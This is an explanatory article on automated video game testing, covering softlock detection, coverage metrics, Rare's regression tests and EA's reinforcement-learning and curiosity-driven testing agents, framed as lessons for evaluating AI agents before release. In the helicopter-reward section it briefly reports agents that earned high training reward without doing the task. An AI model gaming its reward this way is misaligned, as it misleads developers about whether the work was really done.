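# Automated game testing and what it teaches about evaluating AI agents before release

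## How a game is searched for faults

Automated game testing uses programs to play an unfinished video game and find its faults before the public does. Such a program is called a testing agent, and the thing it plays or operates is the system under test. Studios have always paid people to test games by hand, and most still do. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 189 sources, including academic papers and developers' post-mortems and videos, describes manual playtesting as the most common way of testing games in the industry. Programs do the testing that is too large or too repetitive for people.

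Companies that build AI agents now do something similar before they release a model. They run other programs against it, often language models, to look for unintended behaviour. Game testing is older, and in some cases there are counts of what the testers searched, what they found and what players encountered later. Any lesson drawn from games for AI agents is an inference from two separate bodies of work, and it holds only if the differences between them don't undermine it.

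### The test cycle

Testing runs in a loop of search, detection, triage, repair and retest. The testing agent searches by starting the game and pressing buttons to reach different situations. An oracle, which may be a rule, a program or a person, decides whether what happened was a fault. In triage, somebody checks the reports, merges duplicates, ranks the remaining faults and chooses which to fix. Programmers repair the game, and the agent runs again on the new version to confirm the repair and check whether it broke something else. A regression test is a repeatable check that something that used to work still works. Throughout the loop, testers measure coverage, which is the share of a stated set, such as rooms, features or lines of code, that testing has reached.

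*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the agent and the oracle are separate components. A test can fail because of either one. If a door opens without its key, a skilled agent may reach it, but an oracle that recognises only crashes will not report the fault. Even a perfect oracle will miss the fault if the agent never reaches the door. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) note in *Wuji* that some bugs appear only after the player has completed difficult intermediate tasks, so a tester has to be able to play the game.

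For the retest, Luo and colleagues recommend recording the game version, starting state, sequence of actions, expected result and failure together. Even a good record becomes outdated when the design changes. If the designers decide that the door should open without a key, the old test fails although nothing is broken. This happens constantly in production. Electronic Arts' *SEED Applies Machine Learning Research*, an account of the publisher's own testing research, describes studios testing every version of a feature, including versions they later scrap, and building a new test each time a change breaks an old one.

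### A game as states, actions and transitions

*Hyperstate Space Graphs For Automated Game Analysis*, by Cook and Raad, models a game in the usual way, as a directed graph of states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of the game, an action is something the player does, and a transition (g, l, g′) means that taking action l in state g leads to state g′. The state space is the set of all states that some sequence of actions can reach from the start. Other writers use "state space" to mean every state one could describe, including those no legal game produces, such as a chess position with three kings.

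Testers can choose how much detail to include in a snapshot. *x Plays Pokemon, for Almost-Every x* (2025) uses very detailed ones. It treats a Pokémon game as a graph of states connected by button presses. Each state combines the contents of the game's memory with one of the 2^32 possible positions of the random number generator. Two moments that look identical on screen can then be different states, because the next random event will differ.

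The graph allows an exact definition of a softlock, one of the nastier faults in games. A softlock is a reachable state in which the game still runs and the player has not lost, but no sequence of actions leads to a win. Suppose a game has four rooms, and the player starts in a hall. An open doorway leads to a key room with a key on the floor. Two locked doors lead from the hall, one to an empty closet and one to the exit, and entering the exit wins the game. The key fits both doors but breaks in the first lock it opens. If unlocking a door and stepping through it count as one action, the game has eight reachable states.

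| State | Player's room | Key | Win still possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (start) | hall | on the floor | yes |
| 2 | key room | on the floor | yes |
| 3 | key room | in hand | yes |
| 4 | hall | in hand | yes |
| 5 | exit | broken | already won |
| 6 | closet | broken | no |
| 7 | hall | broken | no |
| 8 | key room | broken | no |

Two searches find the fault. The first goes forward from state 1 and finds every state the player can reach, which is all eight. The second starts at the win, state 5, and follows the transitions backwards through 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only the first search finds states 6, 7 and 8, which means the player can reach them but can't win from them. A player who tries the closet first can wander between three rooms for ever. A test that checks only whether a solution exists will still pass the level, because the player can win by the route 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

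Cooper and Bazzaz (2025), in *Stuck in the Middle*, build this pair of searches into a program that generates two-dimensional levels. They add a third category, the sink, which is a place where the player is bound to lose, such as the air below a ledge. If F is the set of states reachable from the start, B the set from which the goal is reachable, and S the set of sinks, then the softlocks are F \ (B ∪ S), the states in F that are in neither B nor S. Their program considers only where the player can move, so it would miss the wasted key unless someone added the key's state to the graph.

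Real games have faults like this. Butt and colleagues cite *Faxanadu*, in which the player spends items to clear blockades. If the player leaves the screen, the blockade returns but the player doesn't get the items back. Such traps can be hard to spot by looking at a level. Mawhorter and Smith (2021), in *Softlock Detection for Super Metroid with Computation Tree Logic*, attribute the difficulty in Super Metroid to speed-dependent movement and the many items that change what the player can do. They simplified the game to a grid of tiles and used a formal logic of branching futures to check whether a player could get permanently stuck. *x Plays Pokemon* assumes that a win remains possible from every state. That is reasonable in a study of how to finish a game, but a tester has to check whether it is true.

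### Coverage and its denominator

Nobody can draw the whole graph for most commercial games. For comparison, Cook and Raad cite Go, which has 361 possible first moves and roughly 10^127 possible states after fifty moves. One way to shrink the graph is to merge states if the player can move back and forth between them. In the four-room game, this leaves four groups joined by three irreversible actions: picking up the key, opening the closet and opening the exit. But their method ideally needs an exhaustive exploration first, which isn't possible in a large game. Testers therefore sample the game and report what share they have reached, a figure that depends almost entirely on what they chose to count.

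Suppose a level has 5 rooms and 20 on/off switches. The switches can be set in 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. An agent that walks through every room and touches nothing has covered 100% of the rooms, 50% of the switch positions (20 of 40) and about 0.0001% of the combinations. If it then turns the switches on one after another, it will have seen every switch in both positions but only 21 of the combinations. Checking all the combinations at one per second would take about 12 days, and each extra switch would double the time.

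The million unseen settings matter only if the switches interact. If each switch works only its own lamp, testing the 40 positions is enough. But suppose a door jams when switches 3, 11 and 17 are on and switch 8 is off. The agent that flipped the switches in order never reaches this case, because it turned on switch 8 before switch 11, so it reports full coverage of rooms and switches and no fault. Yet the jam occurs in one in sixteen settings, and twenty settings picked at random would have had a 72% chance of triggering it. Both methods would almost always miss a fault that needed all twenty switches in one exact arrangement.

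In *ML in Game Production*, a keynote from Electronic Arts (EA), Gisslén (2023) says that high coverage of game states leads to more bugs found and better testing. That is plausible when comparing two runs measured against the same set of game states, but the claim is much weaker for a coverage percentage on its own. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about code. Reaching a function shows that it ran, but not that a rare branch inside it ran, or ran with the values that cause trouble. They would compare testing methods by the faults and behaviours each exposes for the same testing budget.

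### Which faults a program can recognise

Butt and colleagues define a fault as behaviour that is anomalous or inconsistent with the requirements, and sort game faults into 63 categories. In practice, the categories differ for an automated oracle in how much of the requirements someone must write down before it can detect the fault.

Crashes are easy to detect because the program stops and the operating system registers this, so the same oracle can work for every game. A complete freeze is nearly as easy. A partial freeze is harder, since the player may still be able to turn the camera while no other command works. Crash detection alone is not enough. Luo and colleagues cite a study of bug reports at the Chinese developer NetEase, which found that graphical glitches were frequent and that tests checking only for crashes missed them.

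In a softlock, the game keeps running normally but can no longer be won. To detect one, the oracle needs a definition of winning and a way to check that every route to it has closed. When the graph is too big to check every route, testers use time limits instead. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built a small test level at EA with sticky patches of ground and looked at where their agents were when time ran out. A cluster of timeouts in one place is a good hint that players can get stuck there, but the agent may also just play badly at that spot, so someone still has to check.

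An exploit, a way to gain an advantage that the designers did not intend, is even harder to detect because their intention is seldom written anywhere a program can read it. Another of the EA test levels has a wall with no collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes a wall solid. The game's code treats walking through this wall as an ordinary move. A rule against standing inside walls would catch this, but somebody would have to think of the rule first. Such a rule can't catch an exploit made entirely of permitted moves that each work as the programmer meant.

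A balance failure (a strategy, item or level that is much stronger, weaker or harder than intended) may involve no single wrong event. The evidence is a pattern over many games, which the oracle has to compare with the difficulty the designers intended. Butt and colleagues describe two obvious cases: a *League of Legends* bug that let players kill any enemy with one attack, and a computer opponent in *Political Machine* that, playing as George Washington, won every state. Most cases are less clear, and the taxonomy describes "too easy" and "too hard" as subjective terms. A program can measure a 58% win rate very accurately, but the designers have to decide whether that rate is a fault.

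### The size of the job

The best-known workload figures concern *Battlefield V*, a multiplayer shooter from the EA studio DICE. In *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) count 601 features that needed testing, at an average of over 800 hours each. Testing them all by hand would take around 0.5 million hours, or about 300 years of one person's work. In an earlier conference talk, *AI for Testing*, Gillberg (2019) says that playing every combination of map and mode for one hour takes 2,304 person-hours, or 288 people working an eight-hour day. This probably represents 36 combinations with 64 players each, since 36 times 64 is 2,304 and the talk mentions tests with 64 players.

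Both figures come from EA staff who were arguing for automation, and they measure labour, not how much of the state space that labour would reach. An hour per map is a small sample of what can happen on it. Half a million buyers playing for one hour each would match the 0.5 million hours of testing.

Scripted bots, which follow hand-written instructions, already do part of this work in production. A programmer has to write every new behaviour, and the bots tend to go where the script sends them. Two other kinds of agent may be able to find some of their own way through a game.

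Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. In the EA test levels, the description was 27 numbers, the actions were moving, turning and jumping, and the reward was proportional to progress towards a target. Bergdahl and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.98 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one. Such an agent has no set route and can try the wall without a collision mesh, whereas a bot confined to the designers' map of walkable ground will not. The reward affects what the agent searches. An agent rewarded only for winning may settle on one safe path and repeat it, which is why *Wuji* balances winning against exploring.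 Gillberg and colleagues describe some practical problems: the agent needs retraining as the game changes, few game developers know how to write a good reward, and it is hard to find out why an agent gets stuck.

Language-model agents use a model trained on large amounts of text, and often images. The model can follow written instructions, so it needs less preparation for each game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes one such system, TITAN, built for large online role-playing games. One part condenses the state of the game into a form the model can reason about, and another narrows down the available actions. A third keeps a memory of past actions and uses it to correct mistakes. The fourth is a language model that serves as the oracle and reports what it judges to be bugs. This judge can apply requirements stated in ordinary words, which lets a program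 detect some of the harder faults. It can also be wrong, and Luo and colleagues warn that a model can share the errors of the model it evaluates. When a door stays shut, an agent that works from the screen alone also has to work out whether the door is broken or its own key press didn't register.

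## Scripted tests in Sea of Thieves, Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space

*Sea of Thieves* is an online pirate game from Rare, a British studio owned by Microsoft. Rare released it in March 2018 and planned to keep adding to it for years. Studios usually leave smaller bugs until a game has all its features, then fix them in the last stretch before release. Rare's engineers thought this would not work for a game that never stops changing, because each new feature could bring back bugs already fixed for the previous release. Thompson (2019) gives this account in *How Rare Automates Testing for AI (and More) in Sea of Thieves*, after interviewing two of the studio's senior programmers.

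The studio's *Kinect Sports* games had needed a great deal of testing by hand. A host of the podcast SE Radio recalled that Jafar Soltani of Rare had spoken of relying on an "army of manual testers". Once those testers left for other projects, developers lost the confidence to make even small changes to the game.

### What Rare's tests check

Few of Rare's tests play the game as a person would. In a typical test, a programmer sets up a situation, triggers an event and specifies what should follow. Most are unit tests, which check one piece of the game's code, for example by testing whether a skeleton picks up the right item or shoots at a player when told to. Integration tests check that pieces that pass separately also work together. Rare often runs them on small maps built for the purpose, and some of these tests check that a computer-controlled character switches between behaviours in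 the right order.

Multiplayer tests need two programs, the server that runs the shared world and the client that runs on a player's machine. The test checks what happened on the server, then whether the client updated to match. Performance tests detect changes that work correctly but slow the game down, perhaps only on an Xbox One. Latency tests simulate a poor internet connection, because the studio's own network is too good to reveal the faults a poor one causes.

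Before adding a change to the game's shared code, a programmer runs the tests that seem relevant and shows a colleague that they pass. A build server then assembles the whole game from that code and runs all the smaller tests about every twenty minutes, including those the programmer had no reason to think of. The multiplayer, performance and other long tests run overnight. Screens around the studio are green while every test passes and turn red if one fails. Nobody may then add anything more until the team has removed the faulty change and sent it back to its programmer. Running the tests so often also makes the cause of a failure easier to find, because only a few changes can have gone in since the last good run, whereas an overnight failure could come from any change made that day.

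Thompson's main example is a skeleton that sees a player and then loses sight of them. It should go to where it last saw the player and search there. A test for this could put a skeleton and a stand-in for the player on a small map, move the player behind a wall, and check whether the skeleton reaches the right spot in time. The behaviour could break if, for example, somebody changed the code for what skeletons can see, stored the player's position in the wrong variable, or added a feature that accidentally made players invisible to skeletons. In each case the skeleton would fail to reach the right spot in time, so one test catches all of these faults, although it won't show which one occurred.

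Without the regression test, someone has to notice the bug, report it and wait for a fix. If another change brings the bug back a week later, they have to do all of that again.

A skeleton that walked through a wall to reach the right spot would still pass, unless somebody had added a check for walls. Some developers doubt that such tests suit open-ended games. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who build computer-controlled characters. One, at a large studio, had used tests such as whether a character had jumped at all since the start, but found them unworkable in a newer game where too much could happen. *Sea of Thieves* is also open-ended, but Rare may have avoided the problem by fixing the situation in advance, whereas the interviewee's tests seem to have checked characters that were acting freely.

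Because one failure stops everybody, false alarms are disruptive. If a suite has 10,000 small tests and each fails for no good reason once in a million runs, a single run of the suite has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. At 72 runs a day, roughly half of all days would have at least one. With 200,000 such tests, there would be about 14 false failures a day. Soltani's *Adopting Continuous Delivery* lists "flaky" tests, which sometimes fail without a real fault, among the challenges Rare faced.

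### What the suite achieved, and what people still did

The suite has grown to "hundreds of thousands of automated tests", according to Stockdale's *Automated Testing of Shader Code*, a 2024 talk on testing the code that draws the game's graphics. That number measures effort, not coverage, because a thousand tests of skeletons would not detect a fault in the ships.

Thompson reports that Rare built a complete, playable version of the game for internal use more than 100 times before launch. Soltani, summarizing a 2018 conference talk, instead writes "over 100 retail releases". The game had barely gone on sale at the time of the talk, so these were probably much the same builds, some of which went to volunteer players. Either way, Rare could keep the game working during development, which many studios can't do.

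The evidence on bugs is weaker. Soltani describes the bug count as "very low throughout the project" and says that Rare needed only a very small team of manual testers. Thompson concludes that the tests keep the vast majority of game-breaking bugs from reaching players. Neither says how many bugs were found or how many reached players, and both rely on what Rare said about its own system.

The remaining human testers looked at polish and at problems the tests might miss. Members of the Insider Programme, volunteers who played versions with upcoming features, mostly gave feedback on the game itself, but they also did things no programmer would have thought to write a test for. Microsoft's *How Rare Studios made gamers part of its crew* mentions beta players who put an explosive barrel in the bottom of somebody's ship, shot it and ran off. Ron Gilbert, a veteran designer of adventure games,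 argues on his blog Grumpy Gamer (2025) that many failures in a game happen because players do something unexpected, and that unit tests check components of the code but not the game.

Before launch, in Wccftech's *Sea of Thieves Won’t Feel Unfinished or Buggy, According to Rare*, Rare promised that players would never find the game "unfinished or buggy or broken" and pointed to its automated tests. The tests could support only part of that promise, because a game can have too few features even if every feature passes its tests. According to Windows Central's *Rare's 'continuous delivery' aims for rapid Sea of Thieves updates*, a central complaint at launch was that there weren't enough enemies or things to do.

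### Bots that play Battlefield

EA's tests come closer to real play, using scripted bots called AutoPlayers that control a character in a match much as a player would. Gillberg describes uses ranging from narrow scripted cases to soak tests, in which 64 bots fill a match and keep playing to see whether anything fails.

A tester gives each bot an objective, such as move, defend, attack or follow, and settings for how to pursue it, such as fighting back, ignoring enemies or being invincible. In one script, bots defend a randomly chosen capture point and switch to another after a random interval. Built-in rules control the fighting, using facts such as the distance to the enemy and the weapon's range. The game's navigation system supplies a path as a series of waypoints, and the bot's locomotion code works out the controls needed to follow it, with separate code for walking, driving a tank and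 flying a helicopter.

These bots visit far more situations than the skeleton test does, but nobody has stated what should happen in each of them. A bot set to be invincible will cross a battlefield where a player would die, so it can help find holes in the map but can't test whether the crossing is too dangerous. The bots often send actions straight to the game instead of pressing buttons, so they could miss a fault in the controls.

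Scripted tests handled flying poorly. For *Battlefield 2042*, a large multiplayer shooter, EA wanted to check that helicopters could reach every intended place on the map without getting stuck. Gillberg and colleagues explain that early in production, even expert human players found the helicopters hard to steer. The designers also kept changing how the helicopters flew, and nobody had time to rewrite the bot's flying code after each change. *Dead Space* (2023), a single-player horror game set in space, posed a similar problem in its zero-gravity sections, where the player can move and turn in every direction and keeps drifting after letting go of the controls. This movement has six degrees of freedom, compared with three for walking.

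### A trained pilot inside a scripted bot

Gillberg and colleagues kept the scripts and replaced only the locomotion code that worked poorly. An AutoPlayer still follows a script to walk to a helicopter, but when it enters the pilot's seat, a small neural network takes over the controls. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, first on a simple mock-up of the task in another game engine and then in a flat, stripped-down level inside the real game.

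The network's inputs include the positions of the next two waypoints, the helicopter's speed and rotation, and its height above the ground. Its outputs are throttle, pitch, yaw, roll and fire. In each training session the helicopter has to take off, fly through a series of waypoints and land. The reward at each step is

r = α/d + βφ + γδ + ψa

Here, d is the helicopter's distance from the straight line between the last waypoint and the next, and φ measures how directly it faces the next waypoint, from −1 to 1. δ is how much closer the helicopter has come since the previous step, and a is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the weights α, β, γ and ψ. For the helicopters, the team added a penalty for flying sideways or upside down.

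The weights have to be chosen carefully. If all four were 1, a helicopter hovering 0.1 units from the line would earn 10 points per step from the first term, ten times the bonus for arriving. One designer told Jacob and colleagues that suspiciously high scores in training came from agents that had found a way to earn the reward without doing the task.

This reward teaches the network to follow a path, not to look for faults. AutoPlayers generates the waypoints that determine where the helicopter goes. None of the network's inputs describes an obstacle other than the ground, so a crash into a tower may come from a bad path or poor flying rather than a fault in the tower. The trained network lets the scripts reach more of the map, but it doesn't do the open-ended searching that EA's researchers have tried in other work.

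Training agents takes a lot of play, and the team could collect far more of it in *Battlefield 2042* than in *Dead Space*. *Battlefield 2042* already allows many players in one match, so the team could train 250 agents at once on five game servers. Each copy of *Dead Space* supports only one player, and the team managed only 7 agents. At the same speed, the *Dead Space* agents would need about five weeks to gather as much experience as the *Battlefield* agents gather in one day. Limited play also affects the choice of training method. Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old experience, needed less play but gave less stable results, and the team preferred Proximal Policy Optimization, which discards its experience after each update.

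When the team ran the game faster than normal to speed up testing, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of the session because the game's collision detection couldn't keep up. A bug report from such a run would describe a fault that no player could encounter at normal speed. Jacob and colleagues heard of the same physics problem elsewhere. One of their interviewees had an agent that gathered five samples of experience a second and would have needed a couple of weeks to learn anything.

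The finished network also has to be fast. EA's existing scripts make each decision in under 100 microseconds (one ten-thousandth of a second), and Gillberg and colleagues apply the same limit to trained models. To meet it, they kept their networks to between a thousand and a million parameters, which is tiny by modern AI standards. Similar limits exist outside EA. An engineer on a sports game told Jacob and colleagues that he had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents, or 125 microseconds each.

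The game's constant changes were a problem for reinforcement learning too. Gillberg and colleagues advise training on a copy of the most stable version and accepting updates only once training works, so the agent first learns an outdated version of the game. After later changes, the developers will almost certainly have to retrain it and may have to adjust its inputs and reward. The team also tried training from recordings of human pilots, but people found the helicopters too hard to fly, and any change to the game would have made the recordings obsolete.

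Gillberg and colleagues show that it is possible, "although difficult", for a studio to fit a trained agent into a working test system. They set out to increase coverage, but they report no coverage figure from before or after and no count of the defects that the agents found. Their paper provides good evidence about the effort this kind of testing takes, but almost none about whether it finds more bugs than the scripts did.

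### Why most developers still test by hand

Checking old features after every change is tedious, and Eidos-Montréal's *automated game testing* says it takes up a large amount of testers' time. Yet *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc, 2021) found that developers relied almost exclusively on manual play and testers' own knowledge. Among open-source games, only 36 of 491 projects, about 7%, include automated tests, according to *Characterizing Open-Source Video Games from a Software Engineering Perspective* (2026). A review, *Untangling the Spaghetti Code in Game Development* (2026), cites another study that found tests in 25 of 97 projects, covering 15% of the code on average.

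Gillberg and colleagues write that automated testing is already a requirement in most modern, large-scale games. Both claims could be right, because many open-source games are small projects, while a publisher with thousands of employees has more to gain from automated testing and more to spend on it. *Bughunting on a Budget* (Cho, 2022) surveyed 19 developers about 22 released games and found that small independent studios had less clear testing goals and were less likely to test on a regular schedule.

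For *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo asked 12 developers about seven research tools. All 12 regularly tested games by hand, and none used scripts to play them. The table shows how many answered yes to each question; the others said no or were unsure.

| Purpose of the tool | Would like to use it | Could fit it into their workflow | Thought it would bring benefits |
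| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict how hard a new *Candy Crush* level is | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Predict difficulty and when players will quit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explore a complex 3D level | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Explore levels in the style of different kinds of player | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Explore an online combat game (*Wuji*) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Complete adventure games, looking for crashes and dead ends | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Search a 2D adventure game for bugs | 5 | 2 | 6 |

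Across all seven tools, developers said yes in 36 of 84 answers when asked whether they would like to use the tool, but in only 20 of 84 when asked whether they could fit it into their work. Politowski and colleagues call them skeptical, though "not sure" was the most common answer to the second question, with 41 responses to 23 for "no". The researchers recruited their tiny sample from online forums, didn't ask about studio size, and treat the survey as a pilot.

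Several developers worried about paying for tools and training before seeing any benefit, and engineers who can build a test system cost more than manual testers. One developer would run the 2D adventure-game tool on each new version to catch obvious blocking bugs but saw much less use for it beyond that. Another disliked the tool because its makers had tested it on bugs they had defined beforehand: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". Testing on known bugs is a reasonable way to measure how many a tool misses, but it doesn't show that the tool will find new bugs in another developer's game.

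An engineer at a large studio told Jacob and colleagues that test automation was a powerful solution, but that it lost out to other priorities when a game was already in trouble. Rare avoided this problem by starting early. In *Automated Testing of Gameplay Features in 'Sea of Thieves'*, Masella (2019) says that the game had automated gameplay tests from the start, while the rest of the industry had held back because such tests seemed time-consuming and were hard to make reliable.

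A studio can also adopt automated testing late, as Mojang, the Microsoft studio behind *Minecraft*, did when the game had already been on sale for years. Henry Golding, who had worked on *Sea of Thieves*, brought that game's approach to Mojang. In *Lessons Learned in Adapting the 'Sea of Thieves' Automated Testing Methodology*, he describes developers on both games writing fast, reliable tests as part of their daily work, and says that many other studios find this difficult. In an interview with Dave Farley, a software engineer who hosts a podcast, Golding treated much of the problem as one of persuasion, which meant involving developers and winning support from managers. His summary in *Lessons Learned* gives no figures for bugs before and after the change, though such figures might have helped persuade people. *Test Automation Is an Essential Investment for All* (Fray, Billante and Golding,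 2026), the announcement for a March 2026 conference panel that included Golding, still described test automation as "not a widely-accepted practice in the industry".

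## Agents rewarded for exploring, from The Witness to Wuji

Scripted tests check situations that somebody thought of in advance, so finding unanticipated faults takes a search. One of the simplest searches comes from *The Witness* (2016), a puzzle game in which the player walks around an island and draws lines on panels. Casey Muratori, the programmer who developed the game's movement system, explored the island with a tool known as Walk Monster. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a check that players could cross the map as intended. It looked for faults such as places where players could get stuck inside an object or stranded in an area they weren't supposed to reach.

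### Everywhere a player can walk

A search for walkable ground can start at one place where the player can stand and try a short step in every direction. It records each new place it reaches and repeats the process from there until it finds no new ones. A designer can compare this map with the island. If the map continues through a cliff, the cliff has a hole in its collision surface. If the map stops halfway along a path, something invisible is blocking the way. To find traps, the search also has to check whether the player can walk back out of each place.

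Suppose the island is 500 meters across and each step is 25 centimeters. A flat grid would then have 4 million positions, few enough for a computer to try them all. The player in *The Witness* can't jump, so the search needs to record little besides the position on the ground. Gordillo and colleagues call the tool's results impressive but point out that the game is, in practice, two-dimensional. In a game with jumping, the search would also have to record the player's height and velocity. Ten heights, ten speeds and eight directions of travel would turn the 4 million positions into 3.2 billion states.

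Muratori (2018), in *Killing the Walk Monster*, describes the movement system that finally shipped with the game as "provably robust". A proof can rule out a whole class of movement faults, whereas a search with fixed steps may step over a narrow gap. But a proof about the movement code can't show whether a designer has misplaced a rock. The search ran on a commercial game, but neither Muratori's page nor Gordillo and colleagues' account gives the number of faults it found.

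Players later found that they could solve some puzzles in *The Witness* through walls. Natalie's *Solving Puzzles Through Walls, and the No-Wizzies Snipe* describes a trick by the speedrunner Hatkirby, who was planning a route that required solving as few puzzles as possible. From the top of the mountain, the player can solve a panel hidden behind a castle wall. Hatkirby first said this worked because the wall had no collision, then retracted that explanation as false.

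The wall may be solid to someone walking into it, so the trick doesn't show that the search for walkable ground missed a hole. A map of walkable positions would show nothing wrong, because the player is standing in an ordinary place and the oddity is that they can solve a distant panel from there. With 4 million positions and 500 panels, a search for such tricks would have 2 billion combinations to check. It would also need a rule for which combinations count as faults, and the designers may not have minded that a player can solve a panel without seeing it.

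### Paying agents to go somewhere new

Bergdahl and colleagues at EA began with agents that had a target to reach, and ran them in four small test levels. They drew heat maps of where the agents went but gave no coverage percentage. In the follow-up study, Gordillo and colleagues removed the target and rewarded the agents only for novelty.

They built a map 500 meters square and 50 meters high, with climbable walls, elevators and places that the player can reach only by a series of jumps. An agent's location counts as a new place if it is more than 5 meters from every place already on record. Otherwise the visit counts toward the nearest recorded place. The reward is

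R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits to that place so far by all the agents. The first visit earns 0.499, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing. Suppose an agent can step either into a courtyard with about 400 visits or onto a ledge with about 10. The courtyard earns it 0.1 and the ledge 0.49. All 500 visits to a place together pay just under 125, so agents that stay on familiar ground run out of reward.

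Each run lasts one minute of game time. The agent then restarts at a place some agent has already reached, and rarely visited places are more likely to be chosen. Once one agent has climbed a tower, others can start from the top and explore further. This helps with long sequences of jumps, which a single agent might never complete within a minute.

Gordillo and colleagues trained 320 agents at once. They estimated that the map had 25,000 places to reach, and the agents covered 90% of them in around 24 hours, equivalent to 320 days of play at normal game speed. Agents that moved at random reached only the areas that were easy to reach, even though they used the same restart rule. The trained agents did better with a camera view of the level than with only 37 numbers describing their position, movement and surroundings.

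Both the 90% figure and the reward are based only on position. If a door failed only when an elevator was up, agents that had already visited the door 500 times with the elevator down would earn nothing for returning with the elevator up.

To turn the agents' movement into bug reports, the designers draw a boundary around the area where players should be, and the system saves routes that cross it at a new point. One route went through a piece of wall from which the team had deliberately removed the collision surface. Another exposed a fault that the team had not planted, in which agents got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The system also records which places connect to each other, which revealed a third problem, a sloping corner that agents could climb to avoid taking an elevator. After the team adjusted the slope, the elevator was the only way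 up.

The agents can find faults that their developers didn't know about, even in a level those developers built as a test bed. Gordillo and colleagues show that curious agents cover more of the map than random ones. They don't report how many faults each kind found, so it's unclear how much the extra coverage helped, though random agents would have missed any faults in areas they never reached.

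### Where agents run out of time

Both EA studies used the places where agents ran out of time to find spots where players might get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues had planted five areas where agents could get stuck, and their map of timeouts showed all five. Gordillo and colleagues counted how many runs ended at each recorded place. Their agents had no target, so nearly every run ended at the one-minute limit, and the final positions should have been scattered across the map. If most places have about five endings and one has 300, agents are probably getting stuck there.

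This method found all the traps the team had planted. It also found a design mistake, a gap between two platforms that agents fell into and couldn't get out of. Gordillo and colleagues credit the high coverage, since an agent has to touch a trap before it can get caught. That is good evidence that coverage helps with this type of fault, though again there is no comparison with random agents.

The method detects only players who can't move. After a softlock like the broken key in the four-room game, agents would keep wandering, and their final positions would look normal.

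### Telling a shortcut from the intended route

An agent rewarded only for novelty produces an enormous record of movement that somebody has to search for faults. In *CCPT* (Curiosity-Conditioned Proximal Trajectories), Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) used recordings of people playing as a guide to what the designers intended. They recorded six examples of the proper route to each of four hard-to-reach goals, then trained agents to look for other ways of getting there.

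The agent's reward at each step is

R = αc + (1 − α)m + g

Here, c is a reward for curiosity, m is a reward for resembling the recordings, and g is 10 for each step the agent spends in the goal area. The training program picks α at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each run and gives it to the agent as an input. The agent earns the most reward by copying the recorded players when α is 0.1, and by going where few agents have been when α is 0.9, though it still gets the bonus for reaching the goal. A single network therefore learns behavior ranging from imitation to exploration.

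To calculate the curiosity reward, Sestini and colleagues replaced the table of visits with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each situation the agent encounters. The reward grows with the prediction error, so it is usually large in unfamiliar situations and becomes small after many visits. This avoids keeping a separate count for every state, which becomes impractical when a state includes more than a position.

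After training, the system discards every run with α below 0.5 and keeps the routes that reached a goal. It then flags those with an average curiosity reward above a set threshold, because they differ most from the recordings. The recordings serve as a rough substitute for the designers' intentions. One agent used a decorative object to jump over a wall and skip the main entrance. Another learned to use a glitch that allowed endless jumps.

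The team compared this method with three simpler rewards on the same map, in which they had planted bugs:

| Reward | States reached (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |
| CCPT, with α varied between runs | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Equal mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

The agents with the highest coverage did not find the most bugs. Curiosity alone reached 25% more states than CCPT but found ten bugs, three fewer than CCPT, and the system flagged only three of those ten. The extra states were probably far from the routes to the four goals, and bugs that create shortcuts are most likely to be along those routes. Coverage still mattered, because the two methods with the lowest coverage also found the fewest bugs.

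CCPT's advantage may depend on where the bugs were. Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can miss faults far from the recorded routes and that each area needs its own experiment. Their results also don't include false alarms, which matter to anyone checking the flagged routes. They also tested the system on a level in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter *Doom*, with all the enemies and props removed. It flagged a route over a ledge that players weren't meant to reach and another through a hidden path. *Doom* is well known for its secret passages, so the designers may have intended the hidden path.

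### Wuji's population of agents

Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji, the system they described in 2019, on a simple maze and on commercial games. They started by analyzing 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games, and from these they derived four oracles, one for each category of bug. *Automatic Bug Detection in Games using LSTM Networks* (2023) lists the categories as crash, stuck, logical and gaming balance.

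A team that included three developers from NetEase later built oracles for the same categories, which illustrate how such checks can work. The crash oracle checks whether the game's process has ended, and the stuck oracle can use a time limit. For logic, programmers insert rules that must always hold, such as that a tower's level can't fall below 1. For balance, they set limits, such as the most health a monster should have or the least time a player should need to finish a task.

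Oracles based on past bugs are practical because they cover faults that occur in real games, but a new type of fault may not break any of their rules. Graphical faults were outside Wuji's four categories, and the later team added a separate oracle for them.

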